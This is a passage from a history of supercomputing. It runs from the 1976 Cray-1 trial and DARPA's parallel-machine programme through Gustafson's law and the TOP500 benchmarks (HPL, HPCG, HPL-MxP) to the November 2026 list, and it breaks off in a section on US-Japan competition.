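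The STAR also influenced the terms of purchase. Keller (1976), in *CRAY-1 Evaluation*, explains that officials and members of Congress worried that the usual protections for the government expired before a laboratory could convert its programs and find out whether a new machine worked. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the weapons laboratories from the AEC, therefore decided to test machines before buying them. In February 1976 it invited manufacturers to submit a computer for about six months of tests. Control Data and Cray Research replied, but ERDA ruled out Control Data's machine because it would not be ready for about eighteen months. The trial of the Cray-1 began on 1 April.

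ERDA and Los Alamos had set minimum standards, mostly relative to the 7600, then the laboratory's fastest computer. The Cray-1 met all of them:

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar speed | at least 2 times the 7600 | passed on every program sampled |
| Vectors of 20 numbers | at least 3 times | 3.30 |
| Vectors of 100 numbers | at least 4 times | 4.50 |
| Vectors of 500 numbers | at least 5 times | 5.12 |
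| Average time between failures | at least 4 hours | about 7 hours |
| Share of time available | at least 80% | 95% |

The scalar result is more convincing than the vector result. The Cray-1 had no Fortran compiler yet, so the staff could not run whole programs. Instead, they drew short pieces of code at random from the laboratory's real programs, favouring those that used the most time, and wrote each one as efficiently as they could for both machines. They had no converted programs to sample for the vector test, so the laboratory's specialists chose five expressions they considered typical. Keller notes that simpler expressions would have produced lower ratios, and the margin on long vectors was small enough that a different choice might have turned a pass into a failure.

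The reliability figures come from one good four-week period. Over the whole trial, the average time between failures ranged from about 2.5 to 7.5 hours. But 89 percent of the failures were memory errors, and Keller estimated that circuits to correct single-bit errors would make failures nine times rarer. Cray Research added such circuits to later machines. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one of the first customers, the average time between hardware faults was 96 hours in 1979, somewhat better than Keller's estimate implied.

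Keller's ratios also show how much scalar speed mattered. If vector work on medium-length vectors takes up half of a program's running time on the 7600, the program runs 2.8 times as fast on the Cray-1. The imaginary STAR described above, with twice the Cray-1's vector speed but a quarter of its scalar speed, would be faster than the Cray-1 only on programs in which vector operations could do more than about 93 percent of the work.

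Los Alamos had its machine on trial, so the first official customer was NCAR, which took the third Cray-1 in 1977, though the historian Stephen Budiansky names the NSA as the company's first customer. NCAR paid $8.86 million, including about $1 million for disks, and used the machine until 1989. It estimated that the computer did 4.5 times as much work as a 7600. Cray Research had expected to sell about a dozen Cray-1s but sold more than 80, at $5 million to $8 million each.

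### The business after the Cray-1

Cray Research's next machine, the X-MP of 1982, had two processors similar to the Cray-1's, and later versions had four. Each processor had several paths to memory, which relieved the Cray-1's main bottleneck. The largest version had a peak of about 800 megaFLOP/s. Cray himself worked on the Cray-2. Cray Research's *CRAY-2 Description* (1982) presented it as ten times faster than the Cray-1 at a comparable price. The Cray-2 came out in 1985 with a peak of 1.9 gigaFLOP/s, about twelve times the Cray-1's. It sold less well than the X-MP, partly because real programs often ran far below that peak.

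Control Data continued the STAR's design in the Cyber 205, which halved the clock period to 20 nanoseconds and added faster memory and a proper scalar unit. According to the Edinburgh history, the machine largely overcame the STAR's faults, but it still needed long vectors to get near its peak speed. In 1983 Control Data moved the work into a new company, ETA Systems, which aimed to build a multiprocessor version with a speed of 10 gigaFLOP/s. ETA sold only a few machines, and Control Data closed it in 1989.

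In the same year, Cray Research decided it could not afford to develop two large machines at once, so it moved the Cray-3 into a separate firm, Cray Computer Corporation, led by Seymour Cray. The Cray-3 used gallium arsenide chips, which switch faster than silicon but were much harder to manufacture. Its only buyer, the energy research computing centre at Livermore, cancelled the order in 1991 because of delays. NCAR took one machine for testing in 1993, but nobody bought it, and the company went bankrupt in 1995.

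Cray Research stayed independent for only a year after its founder's second company closed. Silicon Graphics (SGI), a maker of graphics workstations, bought it in 1996 for about $740 million. In 2000 SGI sold the supercomputer business to Tera, a small Seattle company that then renamed itself Cray Inc. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray Inc. in 2019 for about $1.3 billion.

These firms had few customers to share the cost of a new design. When Russell wrote, Cray Research had delivered or contracted for six machines. Five were for Los Alamos, NCAR, the European weather centre and the Defense Department, and the sixth was for a computing services firm. Each generation needed new circuits and cooling, and a public buyer might order only once in several years, if its legislature agreed. One decision could therefore do great damage. Livermore's cancellation left the Cray-3 without a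 customer. Control Data had earlier given up the 8600, and lost Cray with it, while it was paying for a machine that Livermore had asked for.

Commercial buyers also cared a great deal about whether a manufacturer offered software. The National Research Council points out that defence users cared little, because they often wrote their own secret programs. Some programs written for the government did reach industry, including NASA's structural analysis code and a Livermore code whose commercial successor car makers came to use for simulating crashes. These programs made supercomputers more attractive to private buyers, and Cray Research did best in the 1980s, as its market widened in this way.

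Dependence on public buyers was only one cause of the decline. Japanese manufacturers had also begun to sell competitive vector machines, and cheap microprocessors were improving faster than custom processors. A company with thousands of business customers could leave the field and survive, as IBM had done in the 1970s, but Cray Research had no other large business.

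## DARPA and the move to many processors

Cray Research and its rivals built machines with a few very expensive processors. In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid companies and universities to try building computers with hundreds or thousands of cheap ones. The weapons laboratories had mostly ordered faster versions of computers they knew how to use, but DARPA was funding a kind of machine that barely existed and that few people could program.

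The money came from the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Japan's state computer projects had helped persuade Washington to fund it. By the National Research Council's count, the initiative spent over $1 billion, but that total also covers chips, artificial intelligence (AI) and military prototypes, and nobody has worked out the share that went to supercomputers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, gives a figure of about $85 million for new computer designs in the fiscal years 1985 to 1987.

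DARPA wanted vehicles that could drive themselves and software that could advise pilots and commanders. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, estimated that such software would need computers a thousand times faster. Kahn did not expect Cray's methods to produce them, because faster circuits gave off more heat and signals already took too long to cross the wires.

DARPA had tried using many processors in one machine before. ILLIAC IV, begun in 1966, was meant to have 256 processors, run at one gigaFLOP/s and cost $8 million. The builders finished 64 processors for $31 million, and the machine ran at about 50 megaFLOP/s. Kahn still thought it a success, since it was the fastest computer in the world for some problems. Stephen Squires, who came from the NSA to run the new programme, thought the designers had used too many untested parts at once. He wanted each project to rely on as few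 new technologies as possible, preferably one, and he spread the money over many designs. By mid-1986 DARPA was paying for 23 projects, and each contractor had to let the others use what it developed.

The NSA meanwhile tried the older approach. Its Project Thoth aimed to build a single machine a thousand times as fast as a Cray. Officials took more than a year to write down what they wanted and another year to sign some of the contracts. By then the technology had advanced, and the agency cancelled the project in 1988 before anyone had built anything.

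### The Connection Machine

The best-known of DARPA's projects began with Danny Hillis, a graduate student in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1981, Hillis proposed dividing a computer's memory into thousands of small pieces and giving each piece its own simple processor, to avoid the delay of moving numbers between memory and processor. Such a machine could store one dot of a picture beside each processor. To smooth the picture, all the processors would simultaneously average their dots with the neighbouring ones.

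Hillis founded Thinking Machines in 1983 with Sheryl Handler, who ran a consulting firm. The next year DARPA agreed to pay $3 million for a prototype with 16,384 processors, with an option on a version four times larger for another $1.65 million. The company used the award to help raise $16 million from private investors, so DARPA supplied less than a quarter of its early funding.

The full machine, the CM-1, was ready by the end of 1985, ahead of schedule. Each of its 65,536 processors worked on one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. A separate computer sent the same instruction to all of them, and each applied it to its own data or sat idle. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*, 16 processors shared a chip, and the 4,096 chips formed a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each chip had a 12-digit binary number and a direct link to the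 12 chips whose numbers differed from its own in one digit. Each hop between chips changed one digit, so a message could reach any chip in at most 12 hops.

The CM-1's simple chips gave off so little heat that air could cool the machine. But it could not run Fortran and had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which made it nearly useless for most scientific work. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, blames Hillis and Handler for designing a $5 million computer for AI laboratories that could not afford it. DARPA deserves part of the blame, because Roland and Shiman found that it had forbidden floating-point hardware in this first group of machines, partly to save money and partly to avoid antagonising Cray and other manufacturers. Taubes counts seven sales of the CM-1, most of which DARPA subsidised, while Roland and Shiman count about a dozen and say DARPA bought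 half.

The CM-2, on sale by the summer of 1987, added Fortran and floating-point chips. Many early customers did most of their computing on those chips and ignored the one-bit processors. In 1989 Thinking Machines made its first profit, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

Many computer scientists doubted that thousands of processors could be useful, because under Amdahl's law a program that is 1 percent sequential can run at most 100 times faster. After a conference in 1985, Alan Karp, one of the doubters, offered $100 to anyone who could make a real scientific program run at least 200 times faster on a general-purpose parallel computer.

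A team at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, won the money in 1988. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes how the team used three programs to simulate waves, an unstable fluid flow and a beam under load on an nCUBE computer with 1,024 processors. Unlike the CM-1's processors, each nCUBE processor had floating-point hardware and could run its own program.

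The team first kept each problem the same size and found that 1,024 processors solved it between 502 and 637 times as fast as one. Communication caused most of the shortfall from the ideal speedup of 1,024. A problem that filled one processor's memory held about 50,000 numbers, which left only about 50 for each processor when all 1,024 shared it. By the team's estimate, a processor then computed for about 6 milliseconds and spent another 4 exchanging data with its neighbours.

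When the team instead gave every processor as much work as before, so that the whole problem grew with the machine, the speedups were between 1,009 and 1,020. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argues that this is the more realistic comparison, because scientists who get a bigger computer usually enlarge the problem instead of running the old one faster. The sequential work stays about the same. If N is the number of processors and s is the share of its running time that the parallel machine spends on sequential work:

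scaled speedup = N − (N − 1) × s

With 1,024 processors and a serial fraction s of 1 percent, the speedup is 1,024 − 10.23, or about 1,014. Amdahl's formula gives 91 for the same two numbers. The formula that gives 1,014 is now called Gustafson's law, although Gustafson credits it to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis.

Sandia had not disproved Amdahl's law, as newspaper stories described in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) suggested, because the 1 percent means something different in Amdahl's formula than in Gustafson's. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Amdahl's is a share of the time on one processor, while Gustafson's is a share of the time on the parallel machine. If the enlarged job takes an hour on 1,024 processors, it would take about 1,014 hours on one. The sequential part would still take a hundredth of an hour, or about 0.001 percent of the total.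 With that percentage, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 1,014.

Nobody could time the enlarged problems on a single processor, because each processor had half a megabyte of memory and the largest wave simulation needed 340 megabytes. The team therefore measured how much time the 1,024 processors lost. If they lost 40 seconds of a 10,000-second run, they were 99.6 percent efficient, for a speedup of 1,020.

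Gordon Bell, a computer designer who also gave the Sandia team a $1,000 prize, doubted that such results meant much for ordinary users. *Ultracomputers* (Bell, 1992) says the thousandfold speedup was extrapolated from about 600. That understates what the experiment achieved, since the large problems did run on the full machine. But Bell's wider point is sound, because the big parallel machines of the early 1990s could reach about 14 of their 20 gigaFLOP/s on a system of 25,000 equations but were hardly any use on the 1,000 equations more typical of supercomputer work. The Sandia programs ran at 70 to 130 megaFLOP/s, no better than a Cray-1 at its best, and by 1988 Cray Research was selling machines with a peak of 2.8 gigaFLOP/s.

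### Killer micros

The company designed the nCUBE's processors itself. In October 1989 Eugene Brooks of Livermore argued in an online discussion that this was a waste of effort, because the best mass-produced microprocessors were already faster than any supercomputer on scalar work. He had run a scalar program on Intel's i860 chip, and even with an immature compiler it ran faster than on a Cray X-MP. New chips came out every few months, and vector work was "the only thing left for them to conquer". Brooks predicted that supercomputers would soon consist of hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, and that the network joining them would be almost the only custom part.

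The economics favoured Brooks, because a company that sells millions of chips can spend far more on each new design than one that sells a few dozen supercomputers. Bell estimated that a dollar in 1992 bought 500 to 1,000 FLOP/s of peak speed in a traditional supercomputer and about 5,000 in a workstation microprocessor.

McCalpin (1989) replied in *Attack of Killer Micros* that speed on scalar work was irrelevant. Some of McCalpin's programs ran more than 100 times faster on an ETA-10 supercomputer than on one of the best microprocessors. Vector work also required much faster memory than ordinary customers needed, so chip makers had no reason to provide it.

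Brooks was right that supercomputers would be built from microprocessors. Paralogos' *The Dead Supercomputer Society* notes that by 1998 the processor in an expensive personal computer had a higher clock rate than Cray Research's best machine of 1994. McCalpin was right that memory would lag behind processors, but buyers accepted this because the chips were so cheap.

From the late 1980s, DARPA shifted more of its supercomputing money to machines built from commercial processors, including Intel's Paragon, Cray Research's T3D and the next Connection Machine.

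### The civilian programme

University scientists had little access to supercomputers in the early 1980s. In 1985 and 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, set up five centres, at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. The centres mostly bought existing machines and gave researchers time on them. The NSF also built a network to connect them, which grew into the backbone of the early internet.

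The centres influenced manufacturers mainly through software. The NSF required the centres' Cray computers to run Unix, an operating system that worked on many makes of machine, and DARPA required it in many of its projects. According to the National Research Council, every supercomputer eventually supported Unix. Software companies could then sell the same program to owners of different machines, which brought in more commercial buyers.

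The High Performance Computing Act of 1991, which Senator Al Gore sponsored, set up a joint programme for the federal agencies covering supercomputers, software, training and a fast national research network. Neely (2014) explains in *The U.S. Government Role in HPC* that the government began to set policy for supercomputing as a whole only when foreign competition grew. Officials justified the programme by citing "grand challenges" such as modelling the climate and predicting earthquakes. DARPA led the programme, and its main goal was a one-teraFLOP/s computer.

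Bell thought the government should wait before buying a teraFLOP/s machine. Intel was offering one with a peak of 1.8 teraFLOP/s for $300 million, and Bell expected one teraFLOP/s to cost about $30 million by 1995. The savings could pay for software and for training programmers. His forecast was slightly optimistic, because the weapons laboratories got their first teraFLOP/s machine at the end of 1996. Waiting would still have saved a lot of money, though companies might have improved their machines more slowly without early orders.

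### The CM-5 and bankruptcy

Thinking Machines won an initial $12 million contract to work towards the teraFLOP/s goal and announced the CM-5 in October 1991. The CM-5 had little in common with the CM-1.

| | CM-1 | CM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 65,536 one-bit processors of the company's own design | up to 16,384 commercial SPARC chips, each with four vector units |
| Instructions | the same one for every processor at each step | each processor works through its own copy of the program |
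| Network | hypercube | tree of switches |

The company gave up the old design because, in Bell's judgement, it suited only a few very large problems and was hard to share among several users. When a program branched, processors on one path also had to wait for those on the other. Each SPARC chip could follow its own path and process an entire number at once instead of one bit at a time. The new tree network was also easier to enlarge than the old hypercube. Doubling a hypercube requires another link on every chip, but a tree can grow by adding layers of switches, with more capacity near the top, where messages from distant parts of the machine meet.

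Thinking Machines made the change late, after its managers had argued about it for 18 months. The SPARC chips they wanted were not ready, so some early machines shipped with slower chips. The CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when the company announced it.

By then Thinking Machines was also losing DARPA's support. In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of some 24 Connection Machines, in some cases paying the whole price. Taubes puts the subsidies at $55 million, a fifth of all the company's revenue up to then. DARPA had also helped Intel, but most other manufacturers had received nothing, and they complained loudly. The Bush administration stopped the subsidies. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Possible buyers had been put off by its debts, which included $36 million for six more years of rent on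 an expensive headquarters. The company survived as a small software business.

### Whether the programme worked

Critics of DARPA point out that most of the companies it backed failed. The National Research Council reprints a list of more than 40 failed ventures in the field, but the list only partly supports the critics because it includes companies such as ETA Systems and Cray Computer that failed with vector machines. Squires had also expected many projects to fail. DARPA dropped two designs from Columbia University, but Thinking Machines adopted the idea of reading many disks at once from one of them. Bolt, Beranek and Newman's Monarch, a more ambitious machine with many untested parts, is harder to defend. Squires approved it despite the lesson of ILLIAC IV, and the project ended in 1989 after cost overruns.

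The charge of favouritism is stronger. DARPA chose designs and also paid for customers' machines, so a company could do well by pleasing DARPA. Henry Burkhardt, whose company Kendall Square Research competed with Thinking Machines, said that vendors with government money "have no interest in solving customers' problems". Burkhardt was not neutral, but the history of the CM-1 supports his complaint. Thinking Machines could sell a computer that almost nobody outside AI research wanted, and it put off building a more useful one.

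The National Research Council judges the programme as a whole more favourably. Japanese companies had caught up in vector machines, and by the Council's account, DARPA's support for parallel machines "threw the entire competition onto a whole new battlefield". American companies led the world in microprocessors and had years of research on connecting them. IBM, Sun and other large firms hired engineers from the failed start-ups, and by 2003 American manufacturers had 98 percent of the world market for technical computers.

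That figure does not measure how much DARPA contributed. American trade measures kept Japanese supercomputers out of the United States for several years, and if Brooks is right, cheap microprocessors would have won anyway. DARPA probably sped up the change by paying for early machines on which people could learn to build networks and write parallel programs. It had also funded some of the university research behind the SPARC chip.

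Software improved less than hardware. In 1994 researchers and manufacturers agreed on MPI, a standard way for processors to exchange messages, and Argonne National Laboratory gave away a version that ran on almost any machine. Users could then keep using their programs after the company that made their computer went out of business. But programmers still had to divide up the data and plan the messages themselves, and in 2005 the National Research Council reported that most users found the tools for parallel machines inadequate.

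## The TOP500 list and how it ranks machines

Parallel machines made it harder to decide which computers were supercomputers. Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, had compiled yearly statistics for a small conference since 1986 by counting vector machines. By the early 1990s, some computers built from microprocessors were faster than many of the machines he counted. So in 1993 Meuer and a colleague, Erich Strohmaier, ranked the 500 fastest computers they knew of, whatever their design. They used results that Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee had been collecting for more than a decade from a test called Linpack. A Thinking Machines CM-5 at Los Alamos came first, with 59.7 gigaFLOP/s.

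The list began as a one-time exercise, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Its compilers produced a second list that November for an American conference, and comparing the two persuaded them to continue. A new edition has come out every June and November since. Hans Meuer died in 2014, and Strohmaier, Dongarra, Horst Simon and Meuer's son Martin now compile the list.

Entry is voluntary. The owner or manufacturer runs the test and sends the compilers the speed, the problem size, a hardware description and, if it wishes, the power consumption. The compilers can query a result, but they do not inspect machines.

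### How HPL works

The current version of the test is High Performance Linpack, or HPL. It solves n equations with n unknowns, and the owner chooses n.

1. The program fills a matrix, a table of n rows and n columns, with random 64-bit numbers. Each row holds the coefficients of one equation, and a separate column holds the right-hand sides.
2. It factorises the matrix by elimination. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown from them, then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from those below, and so on. At each stage it swaps rows to avoid dividing by a very small number, which would magnify rounding errors. This produces two triangular matrices whose product is the original matrix with its rows reordered.
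3. It solves the triangular equations. The last equation has only one unknown left. The program substitutes its value into the equation above to find the next unknown, and works its way up.
4. It puts the solution back into the original equations and checks that the two sides agree, apart from rounding error.
5. It divides the number of operations by the time taken.

Nearly all the work is in the second step. Removing the first unknown changes about n² numbers, each by one multiplication and one subtraction. The next stage changes about (n − 1)² numbers, and so on down to one. The squares from 1 to n² add up to about n³/3, and each number takes two operations, so:

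speed = (2/3) n³ / time

All entries must use this operation count. The rules require 64-bit accuracy throughout. They also forbid methods of multiplying matrices that need fewer operations, because the count would then include arithmetic the machine had not done.

For Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list an n of 24,837,120 and a speed of 1.353 exaFLOP/s. The matrix had about 617 trillion entries, which took up 4.9 petabytes of memory at 8 bytes each. The run required about two-thirds of n cubed, or 1.02 × 10^22, operations. At the listed speed, that takes about 2 hours and 6 minutes. At the listed power of 24.6 megawatts, the run used about 52 megawatt-hours of electricity.

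The TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax, the speed they reach on HPL. It also lists Rpeak, the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every cycle, which can be calculated from the machine's specifications. LineShine, the Chinese machine now in first place, has 13,789,440 processor cores that run at 1.55 billion cycles per second. Each core can complete 128 operations per cycle, and multiplying the three numbers gives the listed Rpeak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s. LineShine's Rmax is 2.198 exaFLOP/s, 80 percent of its Rpeak.

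Few real programs get near 80 percent. HPL does because its arithmetic grows with n³ while its data grow only with n². Frontier performed about 16.6 million operations for every number in the matrix, and it could do many of them while the numbers were in fast memory close to the arithmetic units. Owners therefore usually choose the largest matrix that fits in memory. This is also why the parallel machines that Bell criticised in 1992 did well only on very large sets of equations.

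### One machine, three scores

El Capitan, the weapons computer at Livermore, scores 1,809 petaFLOP/s on HPL. It scores 16,700 on HPL-MxP, which allows lower precision, and 17.4 on HPCG, which depends mainly on memory, so its highest score is about 960 times its lowest.

Dongarra helped to design HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) after critics objected that HPL no longer resembled the work of most supercomputers. HPCG also solves a large set of equations, but each equation involves only the unknowns at one point on a three-dimensional grid and its 26 immediate neighbours. The matrix is therefore almost entirely zeros, with at most 27 nonzero numbers in a row. The program starts from a guess and improves it in steps, each of which reads the whole matrix from memory. The processor uses each number for only one multiplication and one addition before it needs the next, so its arithmetic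 units are idle most of the time.

HPCG ranks the machines in a different order from HPL. In the June 2026 results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), El Capitan is only 9 percent faster than Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, although El Capitan's HPL score is four times as high. Aurora, the exascale machine at Argonne, scores 5.61 petaFLOP/s and ranks below HPC7, a computer at the Italian energy company Eni whose Rmax is little more than half of Aurora's.

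El Capitan reaches 64 percent of its peak speed on HPL but only 0.6 percent on HPCG. In 2003, Schwitters and colleagues found that weapons codes ran at roughly 0.5 to 15 percent of peak. If they still do, the HPCG result is close to their worst case and the HPL result is well above their best. Neither score is a good predictor of a particular program's performance.

HPL-MxP, where MxP means mixed precision, solves a dense set of equations like HPL's but allows low-precision arithmetic, which HPL forbids. The program factorises the matrix in low precision, typically 16-bit, and gets a rough answer. It then calculates in 64-bit arithmetic how far that answer is from satisfying the equations, and uses the rough factors to work out a correction. It repeats the correction until the answer is about as accurate as HPL's. Each round takes a small multiple of n² operations, so almost all the work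 is done in the faster, low-precision arithmetic. The score is still (2/3)n³ divided by the time.

Hardware designed for AI does well on this test, although the test involves solving equations, not training a model. El Capitan's score is 9.2 times its Rmax. LineShine has no separate accelerators for low precision, and its score is only 3.6 times its Rmax. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 chips, has the largest ratio, 24.4. Those chips are far faster at 16 bits than at 64. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists CHIE-4's Rmax as 135 petaFLOP/s, which put it 17th on the main list of November 2025.

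The Green500 ranks the same machines by energy efficiency, calculated as Rmax divided by the average power the machine draws during the test. Researchers at Virginia Tech started it in 2007, when electricity was becoming a large part of the cost of a supercomputer. The current leader is KAIROS in Toulouse, with 73.3 gigaFLOP/s per watt, against 60.9 for El Capitan and 52.1 for LineShine. But KAIROS is small, drawing about 42 kilowatts, and is barely fast enough for the TOP500. The second- and third-placed machines use identical technology, and according to TOP500, smaller installations of the same hardware consistently score slightly higher. The ranking is therefore a better guide to efficient chips than to efficient large computers. It is also incomplete, because owners don't have to report their power use. Microsoft gave no figure for Eagle, which is seventh on the TOP500.

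### Rank as a political goal

Governments and state media use the TOP500 to claim success, although no government runs it. When LineShine kept first place in November 2026, Ma (2026) presented the machine as a "homegrown" achievement in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, written for the state-run *Global Times*. Voluntary entry helps with such claims because owners can choose when their machines appear. The list gives 2025 as LineShine's year, but the machine did not appear in the ranking until June 2026, when it entered in first place.

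Owners also aim for round numbers. Germany's JUPITER joined the list in June 2025 with 793 petaFLOP/s while still incomplete. That November, its owners submitted a new measurement of exactly 1.000 exaFLOP/s. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) called it the first "certified exascale system" outside the United States as a result. A score of 0.99 exaFLOP/s would have made no difference to scientists using the machine, so the owners probably tuned the run until it reached 1 exaFLOP/s.

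National totals are less reliable than the ranks of single machines. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts the United States first with 163 machines and China seventh with 18. China has 3.6 percent of the entries, but LineShine alone supplies 11 percent of the list's combined speed. China's count has also fallen much faster than its computing power could have, from 173 machines in November 2021, according to a Chinese analysis, 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算*. The count fell because most Chinese owners stopped submitting and newer machines elsewhere pushed their old entries off the list, not because they scrapped 155 supercomputers in five years.

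The earlier count was a poor measure too. Many of the Chinese entries were clusters at internet and telecommunications companies, which could run HPL for a few hours but had little need to solve large sets of equations. Manufacturers benefited from entering them because the list also ranks suppliers. Of the 28 machines that dropped out in November 2026, 17 belonged to industry and Lenovo had built 17.

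### Who stays away

Blue Waters is the best-known machine whose owners refused to take part, declining to submit an HPL result in 2012. The National Science Foundation paid for it at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, on condition that it sustain a petaFLOP/s on real scientific programs. William Kramer, who helped to run the project, argued that one test from linear algebra could not represent the variety of scientific work, and that the ranking ignored a machine's cost and how much use its owners got from it. He also thought that the list encouraged bad purchases. A buyer with a fixed budget can rise in the ranking by spending more on processors and less on memory, storage and the network, even if the users' programs then run more slowly.

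Blue Waters had about half the peak speed of Titan, the Oak Ridge machine that ranked first at the time, but about twice as much memory. Later HPCG results support Kramer's view that HPL can rank machines in the wrong order for much scientific work. His alternative, timing a set of real programs, gives buyers better information, but it is a poor basis for a world ranking because laboratories run different programs and keep changing them.

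The compilers partly accept the criticism of HPL, since they now publish HPCG and HPL-MxP results next to it. They still rank machines by HPL because a long series is valuable even when the test has faults, and changing the test whenever computer design changed would have broken the series. According to TOP500, they saw how useful the list was only when they compared its first two editions. The same kind of test has now been used for 33 years, during which the speed of the top machine has increased about 37-million-fold.

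This is a good defence of the test, but the owners who submit results have not been consistent. Intelligence agencies do not enter their secret machines, and codebreakers would have little reason to run HPL anyway. Chinese laboratories have mostly stayed away in recent years. Before LineShine appeared, insideHPC wrote that China was known to have several exascale-class systems outside the ranking.

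The third and largest gap is commercial AI. Microsoft's Eagle has 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips and an Rmax of 561 petaFLOP/s, or about 39 teraFLOP/s per chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are together equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a figure the Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) cites in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. If 15 million H100s ran HPL as fast as Eagle's do, they would reach about 585 exaFLOP/s, 30 times the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list. The real figure would be lower, because many newer chips sacrifice double-precision speed for 16-bit speed, and the chips are spread across many data centres that could not work together on one set of equations. Even so, most of the world's large computing installations are outside the TOP500.

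### The list of November 2026

The ten fastest machines were the same in November 2026 as in June. Five of them exceed or exactly reach one exaFLOP/s on HPL.

| Rank | Machine | Country | Rmax (exaFLOP/s) | Rpeak (exaFLOP/s) | Rmax as share of Rpeak | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 22.0 | 42.2 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 17.4 | 29.7 |
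| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 14.1 | 24.6 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 5.6 | 38.7 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | none submitted by June | 15.8 |

LineShine ranks first because it runs HPL more efficiently, although El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak. Together the five machines account for 38 percent of the list's total speed.

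Only 27 machines on the list were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The list a year earlier had 45, and the two lists of 2018 had 133 and 153. The fastest new machine was HANGANG, a South Korean research machine, in 12th place with 343 petaFLOP/s. The combined speed of the list rose by 4.4 percent in six months to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, and the speed needed for 500th place rose by 7.3 percent to 2.857 petaFLOP/s.

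The organisers, as 翁 relays from the American trade publication Network World, explain that new hardware is going into large AI clusters and that growth has moved from capability systems to capacity systems. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, likewise links the record low to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. The first half of the organisers' explanation is more convincing than the second. A cluster that handles millions of separate requests is a capacity system, but training a large model is a single job spread over thousands of chips, which is much closer to what the weapons laboratories mean by capability.

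ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report, instead describes a mature market in which the leaders keep their places and most change happens lower down. Owners do keep their machines longer than the early lists suggest. Machines that dropped out in November had been on the list for an average of 5.4 years. Keeping machines longer would reduce the number of newcomers even if no chips went to AI companies.

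Some of the decline comes from owners who no longer report their machines. Of the 28 new machines counted by 东方财富网 (the official total is 27), only two belonged to industry and only one was Chinese. Industrial entries have fallen from 258 to 146 since November 2021. But most Chinese owners had stopped submitting well before 2026, so their absence cannot explain why the number of new machines fell from 43 in June to 27 or 28 in November. Competition for chips fits the timing better, though one unusually low edition is weak evidence, and the list does not show whether a missing supercomputer was never built or just never entered.

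## The United States and Japan, from trade disputes to the Earth Simulator

The Numerical Wind Tunnel, which Fujitsu built for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, took first place on the second TOP500 list in November 1993. By then American officials had been worrying about Japanese supercomputers for more than ten years, since Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started two national computer projects.

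The SuperSpeed project began in 1981 and ran for most of the decade. MITI spent about ¥23 billion on it, and six electronics companies did the work, much of it on circuits faster than silicon. The goal was a 10 gigaFLOP/s machine, about 60 times the peak speed of a Cray-1. The Fifth Generation project, which started in 1982 and cost about ¥54 billion, aimed to build computers for artificial intelligence that solved problems by logical inference rather than arithmetic. Its special-purpose machines found few users, and the National Research Council concludes that the project posed little threat to American companies. Its main effect was to alarm the US government into funding DARPA's parallel machines.

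The main competition came from commercial vector machines, which Japan's three mainframe manufacturers began delivering well before SuperSpeed ended. Hitachi's S-810 and Fujitsu's VP-200 arrived in 1983 and 1984, with peaks of 500 to 630 megaFLOP/s. NEC's SX-2 followed in 1985 and reached 1.3 gigaFLOP/s with a single processor, while the largest Cray X-MP reached about 0.8 with four. The Japanese machines also came with good compilers that turned ordinary Fortran into vector instructions.

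The state had helped these companies, but mostly earlier and less directly. The National Research Council points to a subsidised research programme of the 1970s that brought Japanese chip makers to the technological frontier, and to trade policies that kept foreign competitors out of their home market. Unlike Cray Research, the companies also made their own chips and sold thousands of mainframes, so they could develop a supercomputer without depending on it for their income. Cray Research bought some of its memory chips from them.

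### Closed purchasing in Japan

Cray Research sold a few machines to private Japanese companies in the early 1980s, but almost none to Japanese ministries and national universities. This mattered because the government was the main buyer of supercomputers in Japan, as in the United States.

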